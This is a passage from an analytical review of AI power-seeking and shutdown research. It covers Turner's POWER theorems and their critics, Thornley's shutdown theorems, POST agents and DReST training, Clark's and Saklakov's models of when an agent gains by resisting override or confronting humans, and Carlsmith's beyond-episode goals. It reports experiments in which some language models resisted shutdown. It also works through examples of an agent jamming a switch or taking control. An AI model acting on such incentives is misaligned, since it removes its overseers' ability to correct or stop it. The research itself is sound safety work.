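POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

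V(s, γ) is the highest discounted return the agent can get from situation s under a given reward function, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, which the agent can't change. The factor (1−γ)/γ converts the rest into an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

In the example, A has a power of 1/2 and B has a power of 3/4, whatever the value of γ. By this measure, B gives an impatient agent as much power as it gives a patient one, but the impatient agent is less likely to go there.

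A patient agent's best choice can also differ from the one that gives it the most power. In a counterexample from the paper's appendix, one route leads to a place from which the agent can reach three final destinations, and another to a place from which it can reach only two of them. The first place has more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But the route to it is best for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour for any agent whose favourite destination is one of the two that the other route reaches.

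The definition also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. By this definition, everyone has the power to win the lottery, because some choice of ticket wins. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

### What "most reward functions" means

The theorems are about "most" reward functions, and they don't require the rewards to be independent. A reward function can be rearranged by assigning the same rewards to different places. Most reward functions favour B over A if, for every reward function, at least as many of its possible rearrangements favour B as favour A.

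Suppose one place has a reward of 10 and the others have 0. The agent goes to A if the 10 is at A, and to B if it is at B, C, D or E, so four of the five placements favour B and one favours A. Now suppose one place has a reward of 0 and the others have 10. The agent avoids A if the 0 is at A, avoids B if it is at B, and has no preference if it is at C, D or E. One placement now favours each option, and a tie satisfies the definition.

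*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the two main theorems more simply. Both compare options by relabelling places. A first situation contains a copy of a second's options if swapping the names of some places turns every course of action available in the second into one available in the first.

- *States with more options have more power.* If situation s contains a copy of the options in s′, then s has at least as much power as s′ for most reward functions.
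- *Preserving options tends to be optimal.* Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a copy of the options in the region another action leads to, and the agent can enter these regions only by taking those actions. Then the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions.

Both theorems hold for every γ, but the matching condition is strict. They don't cover the example above, because the agent has to pass through B and there is no corresponding place on the way to A. Adding a corridor before A fixes this, since one can then swap the corridor with B and A with C. With independent random rewards, an agent with γ near 0 still chooses B only about half the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires only "at least as many" and so doesn't show that an impatient agent strongly prefers options.

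Other results in the paper apply only to a completely patient agent, which maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent can ignore what it passes through on the way, so the analysis only has to compare the places or cycles where it could end up. These results cover the original example without the corridor, and many more realistic environments. One of them implies that such agents tend to avoid being switched off, as discussed below.

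Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They do prove that power changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that gives strictly more power to a completely patient agent also does so for an almost completely patient one. But the counterexample shows that an action can give more power without being the best choice, and they leave the corresponding result about best choices to future work.

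The paper also acknowledges that agents often have only partial information in real tasks and that trained agents rarely behave optimally. It adds that the results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad's first objection is that something can help an agent achieve its goals without the agent pursuing it. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

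- *Goal Realization*: certain things would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek some money, few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an agent would go as far as trying to rule the world, and he concludes that the leading arguments don't show this.

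Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes a similar point about costs. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so replying that a superintelligent agent could acquire power at little cost assumes something about the agent's desires. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that such arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

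Carlsmith gives the best reply, and his argument doesn't depend on what most possible agents would do. He considers systems that plan, understand their situation and already behave in unintended ways because something is wrong with their objectives. Power would help these systems too, so other things being equal they have reason to gain and keep it. His argument requires only that some of them seek power in ways that matter. We can't assume that such a system has the scruples Thorstad describes, because the argument is about systems whose objectives are faulty.

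Thorstad responds that the fault might be small. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Catastrophe requires a much worse fault, such as giving far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or what he calls *rapid swamping*, in which a system values its goal so much that achievable progress towards it outweighs that harm. He doubts that training will produce such extreme faults in systems with a good understanding of human values. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

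That answer shows that the model could say the right thing, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do while carrying out a long task. Still, Thorstad is right that an argument from usefulness alone doesn't determine how far an agent would go.

### Three objections to the theorems

Thorstad calls his first complaint about the theorems *premise shifting*. Turner and colleagues argue mainly that agents will avoid being switched off. This helps explain why people couldn't easily stop an AI that was already trying to take control, but it doesn't show that an AI would try. Their conjecture about resources would help fill that gap, but an agent can preserve its options without taking everything. Thorstad cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering humans could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

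An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with resources directly. But Tarsney (2025) says in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the theorem relies on detailed assumptions about the environment, including how resources spent in one region produce new resources later. It therefore gives only limited support for a claim about a wide range of situations.

In the next objection, Thorstad imagines a place called Dreamland. Its designers replace the single state that represents being switched off with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between these states but never leave. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of every option available elsewhere, so the theorem about preserving options implies that most reward functions favour going there.

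The same thing happens in the small example if A becomes a network of 100 connected rooms. With independent random rewards, a very patient agent's best place to settle is one of those rooms 100 times out of 103, so it now avoids B about 97% of the time.

Thorstad argues that either answer to this example is a problem for Turner and colleagues. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers could solve the problem by building one. If a sophisticated agent would notice that counting one sheep is much like counting another, the number of states doesn't matter much, but the argument that agents avoid being switched off also depends on that number. If all 100 rooms in the small example have the same reward, the agent goes back to choosing B 75% of the time.

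The second answer seems right, so a count of options means little until someone explains which differences matter to the agent. Some arguments that count options are still useful. A person with $1 million can do many things that differ in ways most people care about, while the states in Dreamland differ only in their labels.

The last objection is to counting rearranged reward functions. Suppose an agent values A at 10 and everything else at 0. Four of the five rearrangements favour B, but this agent still goes to A because it maximises its own rewards. The count would be informative if training could easily have produced one of the other versions, but Thorstad doubts that it could. He prefers helping an old woman across the street to robbing her, and he doesn't think he could easily have had the opposite preference. Giving him more crimes to choose from would increase the number of rearrangements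 that favour crime, but it wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

### Replies to the counting objection

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theory from optimal agents to any decision-making procedure that someone can redirect by changing a setting, such as the reward used in training. Suppose that for each setting that sends the procedure to A, several rearrangements of that setting would send it to B. Then most settings send it to B, even if the procedure makes mistakes or has learned only part of its environment.

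This is a good reason to think the earlier theorems matter for imperfect agents too. It also applies the count to the process that produces an agent, rather than to the agent's mind. An engineer who can train a system to pursue many different objectives has a procedure of this kind, and many of those objectives might favour B.

It only partly answers Thorstad, because the engineer doesn't pick settings at random. Turner and colleagues had already accepted that some reward functions are more likely than others and that designers try to choose good ones, but they replied that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Whether that is true depends on how training works, so counting rearrangements can't settle it.

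The counting objection doesn't apply to Carlsmith's argument because he never treats goals as random. He instead has to show that training is likely to produce harmful long-term goals, which a later section discusses.

### What follows from random desires

Gallow instead grants that an AI's desires are random and asks what instrumental rationality would then imply. He assigns a random value to each way the world could turn out. These values are independent of one another and have the same average, and each is equally likely to fall above or below that average by any given amount.

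For a single choice between two actions, he proves that the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. In the small example, a patient agent chose B three quarters of the time because it also made the later choice and could pick the best of C, D and E. If a lottery made that choice instead, the agent would compare R(A) with the average of the three rewards and choose B half the time. So options are valuable because the agent can choose among them later, not because there are more places where it might end up.

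He finds three biases in what an agent with random desires will choose:

- *Leaving less to chance.* An uncertain action averages over several outcomes, so its expected value is less likely to be very high or very low. This makes no difference between two actions, but with three or more, an extreme value is more likely to be the highest. If the values follow a bell curve and the agent can choose one certain outcome or either of two different coin flips, it picks the certain outcome about 37% of the time and each coin flip about 32%.
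- *Keeping its desires.* This supports one item on Bostrom's list.
- *Having more choices later.* Gallow distinguishes this from seeking power, resources or survival, although they can overlap in particular cases.

He finds no general bias towards survival, intelligence, technology or resources. A new and disruptive agent might leave more to chance by surviving than by ending its life. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the second bias. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

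Gallow's assumption that the values are unconnected is convenient but unrealistic. Most agents that want paperclips will value two similar piles of paperclips about equally, so their desires don't look like independent random numbers.

Tarsney reaches a more favourable conclusion about power. He measures it by the set of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even accept some risk to reach it. Money might have this effect if it helped with every possible goal. But Tarsney notes that real options can rarely be ranked this way, because gaining one usually means losing another.

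He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what such agents would choose. Suppose there are three outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them and has an equal chance of the other two. In another, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

| What the agent wants | Expected value of ruling one out | Expected value of favouring one |
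|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and two are worth 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Predicting which situation an agent will prefer requires knowing which kind it is.

Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find such a chance attractive unless they already expected very good results or the drawbacks were very large. The thesis predicts much less in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other possibilities.

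### Goals that weaken the effect

Options lose value as a deadline approaches. If the agent in the small example has T steps left and weights them equally, it chooses B with probability 3/4 − 1/(4T). This is 72.5% with ten steps left, the same as with γ = 0.9 and no deadline, and 50% with one step left. Urgency has a similar effect. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own intelligence would delay the delivery.

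Neither limit helps if an agent can gain power quickly. An agent with an hour left still has reason to seize a resource that would help it within that hour. Demski had the same worry about a system with a very short horizon.

A target that the agent can fully meet has a different effect. Suppose a very patient agent cares only whether the place where it settles is good enough, and each place independently has a 90% chance of qualifying. About 10% of such agents strictly prefer B, because A isn't good enough and at least one of the other places is. About 0.1% strictly prefer A. The remaining 90% have no preference, so even a slight disadvantage to going to B would make them choose A. If each place has only a 10% chance of qualifying, about 24% strictly prefer B and 7% strictly prefer A.

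This protection weakens when the agent can't be certain of success. If the shop program is built to maximize its chance of earning $100,000 over ten years, it can keep gathering cash long after success is likely, because each extra dollar slightly reduces the chance of failure. A lower target is easier to reach, but the program still has reason to guard against bad luck. Designers could avoid this by also setting a probability of success that counts as high enough, such as 95%.

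Rules of conduct can block power-seeking directly. Tarsney points out that if agents can have strong aversions to particular actions, no instrumental goal is certain to attract all of them. But he suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should consider an attraction to power as likely as an aversion to it. Power-seeking could then still be more likely than not. Designers, however, can train an agent to avoid certain actions.

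Whether a rule is a penalty or an outright ban matters more as the agent's time horizon gets longer. Suppose the shop program could spread false rumours that would drive a competitor out of business and add $20 to its weekly profit. If the owner sets a $1,000 penalty for this, the one-week program refrains, but the ten-year program pays the penalty because it gains $10,400. This is a small case of Thorstad's rapid swamping, in which a benefit that builds up over time outweighs a fixed cost. An outright ban on spreading false rumours would stop both programs. The ten-year program could still rent every empty shop on the street, if that were profitable, because the ban doesn't cover it.

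## Patience and the willingness to be switched off

Suppose the shop's owner decides after two years that the ten-year program is doing harm and tries to switch it off. The program's goal still counts the profit from the remaining eight years, which the program would lose if she succeeds. If it can disable the switch for less than the profit it predicts, doing so serves its goal. A one-week program has less reason to resist because it would lose at most a few days' profit.

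Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes the task facing designers as building an agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues goals competently.

The problem arises for agents that know about the off button and can interfere with it. It doesn't arise for MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people can turn it off and couldn't stop them. A program that does nothing would meet the first two conditions, but developers might then build useful agents that don't meet them.

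### From preferences to the button

Thornley's First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. If the agent prefers what happens when nobody presses the button, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers what happens after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, wants a better chance of the outcome it prefers, doesn't mind the act of interfering, and gives up nothing by interfering.

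An agent could avoid both kinds of interference if it had no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows why this is hard to arrange. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one. If it can compare every pair of runs, it can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

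### The Third Theorem

Interfering with the shutdown button usually takes time and resources that the agent could have spent on its goal. The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes interfere anyway.

Thornley represents a *trajectory*, a complete sequence of situations and actions, by a list of *utilities*. Each utility measures how far the agent achieves its goals at one timestep. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means that the agent gets a utility of 6 at the first timestep and 2 at the second, then shuts down at the third because someone has pressed the button.

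The theorem needs the agent to accept less now for more later in at least one case, which Thornley calls *Minimal Patience*. Let a, b and c be sequences of utilities, possibly empty, and let i and j be the utilities at an earlier and a later step. Take ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ as the starting point. For some such values, and some positive amount e and multipliers k and l, the agent ranks two variations on it as follows:

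- ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ is better than the starting point.
- ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩ is worse than the starting point.

In other words, it would give up e early to gain ke later, and it would turn down an extra e early if that cost it le later. The theorem has four other conditions:

- *Option Set Independence*: the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
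- *Pareto Indifference*: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- *Completeness*: given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.

The proof compares ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ with ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩. The two are identical until the step at which the agent would have received j. By Completeness, there are three possibilities:

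- *The agent prefers to continue.* By Minimal Patience, it likes ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ even better, so by Transitivity it prefers that to ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩. It would give up e early to avoid the later shutdown.
- *The agent prefers to shut down.* By Minimal Patience, it likes ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩ even less than continuing, so by Transitivity it prefers ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩ to that. It would forgo an extra e early to bring about the later shutdown.
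- *The agent is indifferent.* Both conclusions follow, by the same reasoning.

A more patient agent needs a smaller k or l to make these trades. For a given later gain or loss, it will therefore sacrifice a larger e.

Thornley illustrates the theorem with the fact-finding agent, whose utility at each step is the number of facts it discovers. He assumes that a last step with no discoveries makes no difference to it. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, which seems a low standard for a useful agent. Then:

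- ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ is better than ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩.
- ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ is exactly as good as ⟨50, shutdown⟩.
- By Transitivity, ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ is better than ⟨50, shutdown⟩.

The agent would therefore give up 50 facts at step 1 to prevent shutdown at step 2. It could use the time and computing power those facts required to keep people away from the button. If it discounts exponentially, it will give up any number of facts below 101γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, it would give up as many as 90.

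The theorem also allows the opposite result, an agent that pays to be shut down. Suppose the shop program expects to lose $200 a week for the next ten weeks and weights them equally. Being switched off now would save $2,000, so it has reason to spend up to that amount to get the owner to switch it off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses a design from 2016 that relies on this effect. Every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero, so the agent shuts itself down as soon as it can. The paper describes such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful. An agent that needed people to press the button might be less safe, because alarming them could be an effective way to get it pressed.

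The theorem establishes preferences between trajectories. Whether an agent interferes also depends on whether it has a method available and can afford it.

### Which condition to give up

An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must break at least one of the conditions in Thornley's theorems. For each condition, he asks whether designers could train a useful agent to break it, and whether doing so would help keep the agent shutdownable. He finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes. For example, he doesn't see how intransitive preferences would help.

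Stuart Armstrong's 2015 proposal gives up Option Set Independence. It adds a correcting term to the agent's utility so that the agent is always indifferent to the button. For example, if shutdown would cost the shop program $500 in profit, the term would credit it with $500 for shutting down. Thornley thinks the approach has some promise, but Nate Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents still fail to be shutdownable.

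Designers could also train an agent to dislike interfering with the button. This violates Pareto Indifference, because the agent would distinguish between trajectories with the same utilities and the same time of shutdown. Thornley worries that an agent that has learned not to block the button could still mislead people about its behaviour, build a decoy button, or get another agent to do the blocking. Thornley also worries that the aversion could be strong enough in training but too weak when the agent later finds an unusually good opportunity. The shop program's $1,000 penalty for spreading rumours failed over ten years for the same reason.

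*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) deals with weak aversions by giving the shutdown instruction *lexical priority*, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for evading the instruction. The agent may still fail to recognise some forms of evasion. If it applied the priority strictly, it might also abandon useful work to make disobedience very slightly less likely.

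### Making the agent impatient

Trainers could instead reduce an agent's patience by giving it much less reward for later results. Thornley considers this promising, but each reduction that makes the agent safer also makes it less useful. An agent without even Minimal Patience considers only its next step, which lasts only until its next action. He expects such an agent would look to people as if it were flailing about.

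A little patience is enough for the theorem to apply. With γ = 0.1, the fact-finding agent would still give up 10 facts to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from finding 101 at the next step. It wouldn't give up 11, but it also wouldn't give up 11 to build a tool that found 101 at the next step. An impatient agent will give up less to keep running because it will give up less for any later gain.

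The safety of an impatient agent therefore depends on how hard it is to interfere with shutdown. If the shutdown button is a physical switch in a locked room, reaching it may take more effort than the agent considers worthwhile. If shutdown depends on a line of code that the agent can edit, even a very impatient agent may find the edit worthwhile.

### No preference about length

Thornley's own proposal gives up Completeness. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), he suggests training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. Such an agent prefers 5 facts to 4 when two runs are the same length, but has no preference between any two runs of different lengths.

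Lacking a preference in this way differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will prefer one of them if it offers an extra $100. But someone torn between law and teaching may still be torn after the law firm adds $100 to its offer. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a *preferential gap*.

The gap blocks the argument in the example of the 101 facts. A POST agent still prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, because both last the same length of time. But it has a gap between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it doesn't follow that the agent would give up 50 facts to avoid shutdown.

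An agent with no preference between leaving the button alone and interfering with it might do either. Thornley therefore proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a property he calls *Neutrality+*. Roughly, the agent compares its options separately for each length of run and ignores how they affect the chance of each length.

Suppose the shop program estimates a 50% chance that the owner will switch it off on Wednesday. Otherwise it will run until Saturday. For $100, it can jam the switch and reduce that chance to 10%.

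| | Profit if it stops on Wednesday | Profit if it runs until Saturday | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | $300 | $600 | $450 |
| Jam the switch | $200 | $500 | $470 |

A program that maximises expected profit jams the switch, but a neutral program leaves it alone because jamming would make it $100 worse off whichever day it stopped. If jamming were free, the two options would be equally profitable whichever day it stopped, and the neutral program might jam the switch by chance.

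### Training for neutrality

To produce such agents, researchers have used a reward called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). It pays an agent less for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so the agent does best by varying the length at random and performing well at each one. Two scores measure the result. If P(n) is the probability that a run lasts n steps, then

Neutrality = −Σ P(n) log₂ P(n)

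Usefulness = Σ P(n) × (expected coins in a run of n steps ÷ the most an agent could expect in n steps)

With two possible lengths, Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

The coins come from *gridworlds*, small grids in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) found that simple agents trained with DReST learned to be both useful and neutral. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks. Its agents scored 11% higher on Usefulness than the baseline with the training algorithm PPO and 18% higher with A2C. A fine-tuned language model reached maximum Usefulness and almost maximum Neutrality.

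A version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* on LessWrong gives results for two language models:

| | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59% → 1% | 53% → 0% |

After training, influencing shutdown was almost never either model's most likely choice, but its average probability was still between a fifth and a third. That would be far too high for a system with many chances to interfere. The gridworld results show that training can produce neutral behaviour when there are only a few simple ways to influence shutdown, but a capable agent might find others.

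### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that neutrality imposes a high *safety tax*, a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or 10 if it presses a button that lengthens the run. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 10 coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 5.5. Both get the maximum score for Usefulness, because each collects as many coins as the length of its run allows. The loss has no upper limit, since the longer run could offer any number of coins. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

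He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they'll be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. The comparison is accurate, but the shop program leaves its switch alone because it similarly ignores that jamming the switch would affect how long it runs. Some loss of usefulness therefore comes with this protection.

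The drawback may be acceptable when people decide how long the agent runs, because they can extend the run themselves. It would be more serious for a robot that has to recharge its own battery, if the robot treated running out of power as just another run length.

### When someone asks the agent to stop

Thorstad also doubts that the shutdown theorems show much about catastrophes. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once asked, either because it cares about people's wishes or because it takes the request as evidence that continuing would be harmful.

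Suppose continuing is worth 100 to an agent if all is well and −1,000 if it is causing a disaster. If the agent thinks the chance of disaster is 1%, continuing is worth 89. If an urgent request to stop raises that chance to 20%, continuing is worth −120, so the agent should stop. The request has this effect only if the agent's goal counts the disaster as a loss. An agent that cares only about profit would treat the same request as a warning that someone is about to switch it off.

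Thorstad accepts that designers may fail to make agents that always do what people want. But he points out that ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe would require a much worse failure. Thornley's worries about trained aversions partly answer this, since an agent's respect for requests could also turn out to be too narrow or too weak. Thorstad replies that designers need to train a special aversion to interfering with shutdown only if the agent is otherwise disposed to resist, which is the point in dispute.

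Thorstad raises a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which implies that sufficiently patient agents will often avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. Thorstad thinks this ignores how agents generalise. For example, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one.

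Thorstad finds the experimental evidence limited too. In one study of 13 language models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 kept working on maths problems in 88% to 95% of runs after a warning that the next request would shut them down. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by other researchers, explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in all three models tested. Unclear instructions could therefore explain much of the resistance, and none of the tasks involved a catastrophe.

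### Goals that take time

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, sets out when an agent should regard human override as a cost. Suppose the agent expects to achieve X if nobody intervenes. If people intervene with probability v, and an intervention costs the agent L on average, it expects to achieve X − vL. Clark's argument for a positive L has several conditions:

- The goal must require the agent to keep operating for some time with the same objective.
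- The goal must not itself require human welfare. Clark treats goals that do separately.
- The agent must be *settled*, meaning that it doesn't expect overseers to correct either its goal or its mistakes.
- The agent's preferences must be complete, which excludes POST agents.

An agent that can finish its task immediately loses nothing if it is shut down afterwards. The same is true if it can start a process that continues without it. For example, if a shop program sets up automatic orders before it stops, switching it off would do little to stop those orders.

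The condition about correction also matters when an agent is certain of its goal. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the owner will override the shop program, and an override would reduce its profit by $60,000 on average. The expected loss from override is $3,000. If her supervision also prevents mistakes that would cost $4,000 on average, the program's expected profit is $1,000 higher with her in charge.

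This narrows the disagreement with Thorstad. Both arguments can be sound because Thorstad's is about cooperative agents, which treat requests as information, and Clark's is about settled agents, which don't. It remains unclear which kind of agent training produces. Clark acknowledges that people disagree about how common settled agents are, and concedes that his argument establishes an incentive without showing how strong it is.

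Clark argues that even a goal of promoting human welfare may not protect people's ability to switch an AI off. Such a goal rules out eliminating humanity, but it might allow the AI to manipulate the few people who control the switch. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare, harm to 100 overseers in a population of 10 million affects only one person in 100,000. A goal that forbids manipulation outright, or one that counts losing control over AI as a harm to everybody, would solve this problem.

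### A threshold for confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how patient an agent must be before it gains by taking control from humans. His agent earns a reward r at every step and faces a probability p of permanent shutdown at each step. If it never confronts them, its expected discounted return is

r/(1 − γ(1−p))

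If it confronts them, it pays a one-time cost C and earns no reward during that step. After that, it earns r forever with no risk of shutdown, for a total of

−C + γr/(1−γ)

When C is zero, the two are equal at

γ* = (1−√p)/(1−p) = 1/(1+√p)

Above γ*, confrontation pays. The corresponding effective horizon is 1 + 1/√p steps, which can be much shorter than the average time until shutdown:

| Chance of shutdown per step | Average steps until shutdown | γ* | Effective horizon at γ* |
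|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.990 | 101 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.909 | 11 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.760 | 4.2 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.667 | 3 |

With a 1% risk of being switched off at each step, an agent with an effective horizon of just over 11 steps would confront people, although it would expect to run for about 100 steps if it cooperated. The threshold is this low because the agent loses only one step's reward by confronting them. If confrontation brings a further loss, more patient agents will accept a larger one. With a 1% risk and γ = 0.99, the agent would give up almost another 49 steps' worth of reward, compared with fewer than four with a 10% risk and γ = 0.9.

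These figures depend on the strong assumptions that the agent always succeeds if it tries to take control, that its reward is constant and positive, and that it gets nothing after shutdown. Saklakov's "aligned" agent never confronts people because he stipulates a prohibitive penalty for doing so, so the model doesn't show how to build such an agent. He also claims that almost every reward function gives an agent reason to avoid shutdown, but the power-seeking theorems he relies on show this only for most reward functions in certain environments.

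The threshold changes considerably if confrontation can fail. Suppose the agent loses only the step it spends on confrontation, but a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown. With a 1% risk and γ = 0.99, the agent should try only if its chance of success is above 51%. With γ = 0.999, a chance of about 9% is enough. The model is more useful for showing how patience affects an agent's willingness to gamble than for predicting when a real system would act.

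It also treats the risk of shutdown as fixed, although operators would probably respond to how the agent behaves. If cooperating reduced the risk from 1% per step to 0.01%, the effective horizon needed to make confrontation worthwhile would rise from 11 steps to 101. An agent with γ = 0.95 would then do better to cooperate.

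## How training could produce goals that outlast its episodes

The calculations above assume an agent that already cares about later rewards. Trainers can't directly choose what a neural network will care about. They repeatedly adjust the network according to its scores. A shop program scored on one week's profit at a time might still come to care about profit in year ten. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls this a *beyond-episode goal*, meaning a goal about outcomes later than any the training responds to.

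### What counts as an episode

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is whatever natural-seeming unit the trainers call an episode, often because they give a reward at the end of it. The *incentivised episode* is the span of time over which an action's consequences affect training updates. If the updates depend only on what happens within ten minutes of an action, training puts no direct pressure on the model to optimise for anything later.

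The incentivised episode can't be longer than the training run. If training starts on 1 January and ends on 1 July, it can't respond to anything that happens more than six months after an action. The incentivised episode may be much shorter than that, but trainers can't assume it matches what they call an episode. To find its length, they have to trace how an action's later effects could influence the training updates.

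Ordinary training rewards a language model for work on one token that helps with later ones, such as planning a rhyme. The incentivised episode is therefore longer than a single token, even though someone might call each token prediction an episode.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, so one conversation can contain several episodes. For example, when a model does a task and then checks its work for mistakes, the two steps are different episodes if trainers score them separately. An episode can also span many conversations if one reward covers them all.

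### The daily dilemma

Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an agent whose trainers call each day an episode. Once a day, the agent can either take 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent.

Over 100 days, always taking earns 100. Always giving earns 990, because only the last day's gift arrives too late to count. Yet on any single day taking is better by 1, whatever happened the day before:

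| | The previous day's agent gave | The previous day's agent took |
|---|---|---|
| Take | 11 | 1 |
| Give | 10 | 0 |

One might expect training to favour giving, since agents that give collect far more reward. But policy-gradient training favours taking if it credits each action only with that day's reward. Suppose the agent takes with probability p. It receives an average of 10(1−p) from the day before, whichever action it now chooses. Taking therefore always scores 1 more than giving, and the updates keep raising p. Meanwhile the average daily reward is

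p + 10(1−p) = 10 − 9p

which falls from 10 to 1 as p rises from 0 to 1. Training makes the agent steadily worse off, because no update credits yesterday's choice with the 10 that arrives today. Here the day really is the incentivised episode.

If the trainers also credited each action with the next day's reward, giving would add 10 and taking would add 1. The incentivised episode would then be two days long, although everyone might still call a day an episode. If the next day's reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, giving scores higher whenever γ is above 0.1. The button example in *Open Problems with Myopia* has the same threshold, with refraining from pressing the button corresponding to giving.

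### What happened when researchers tried it

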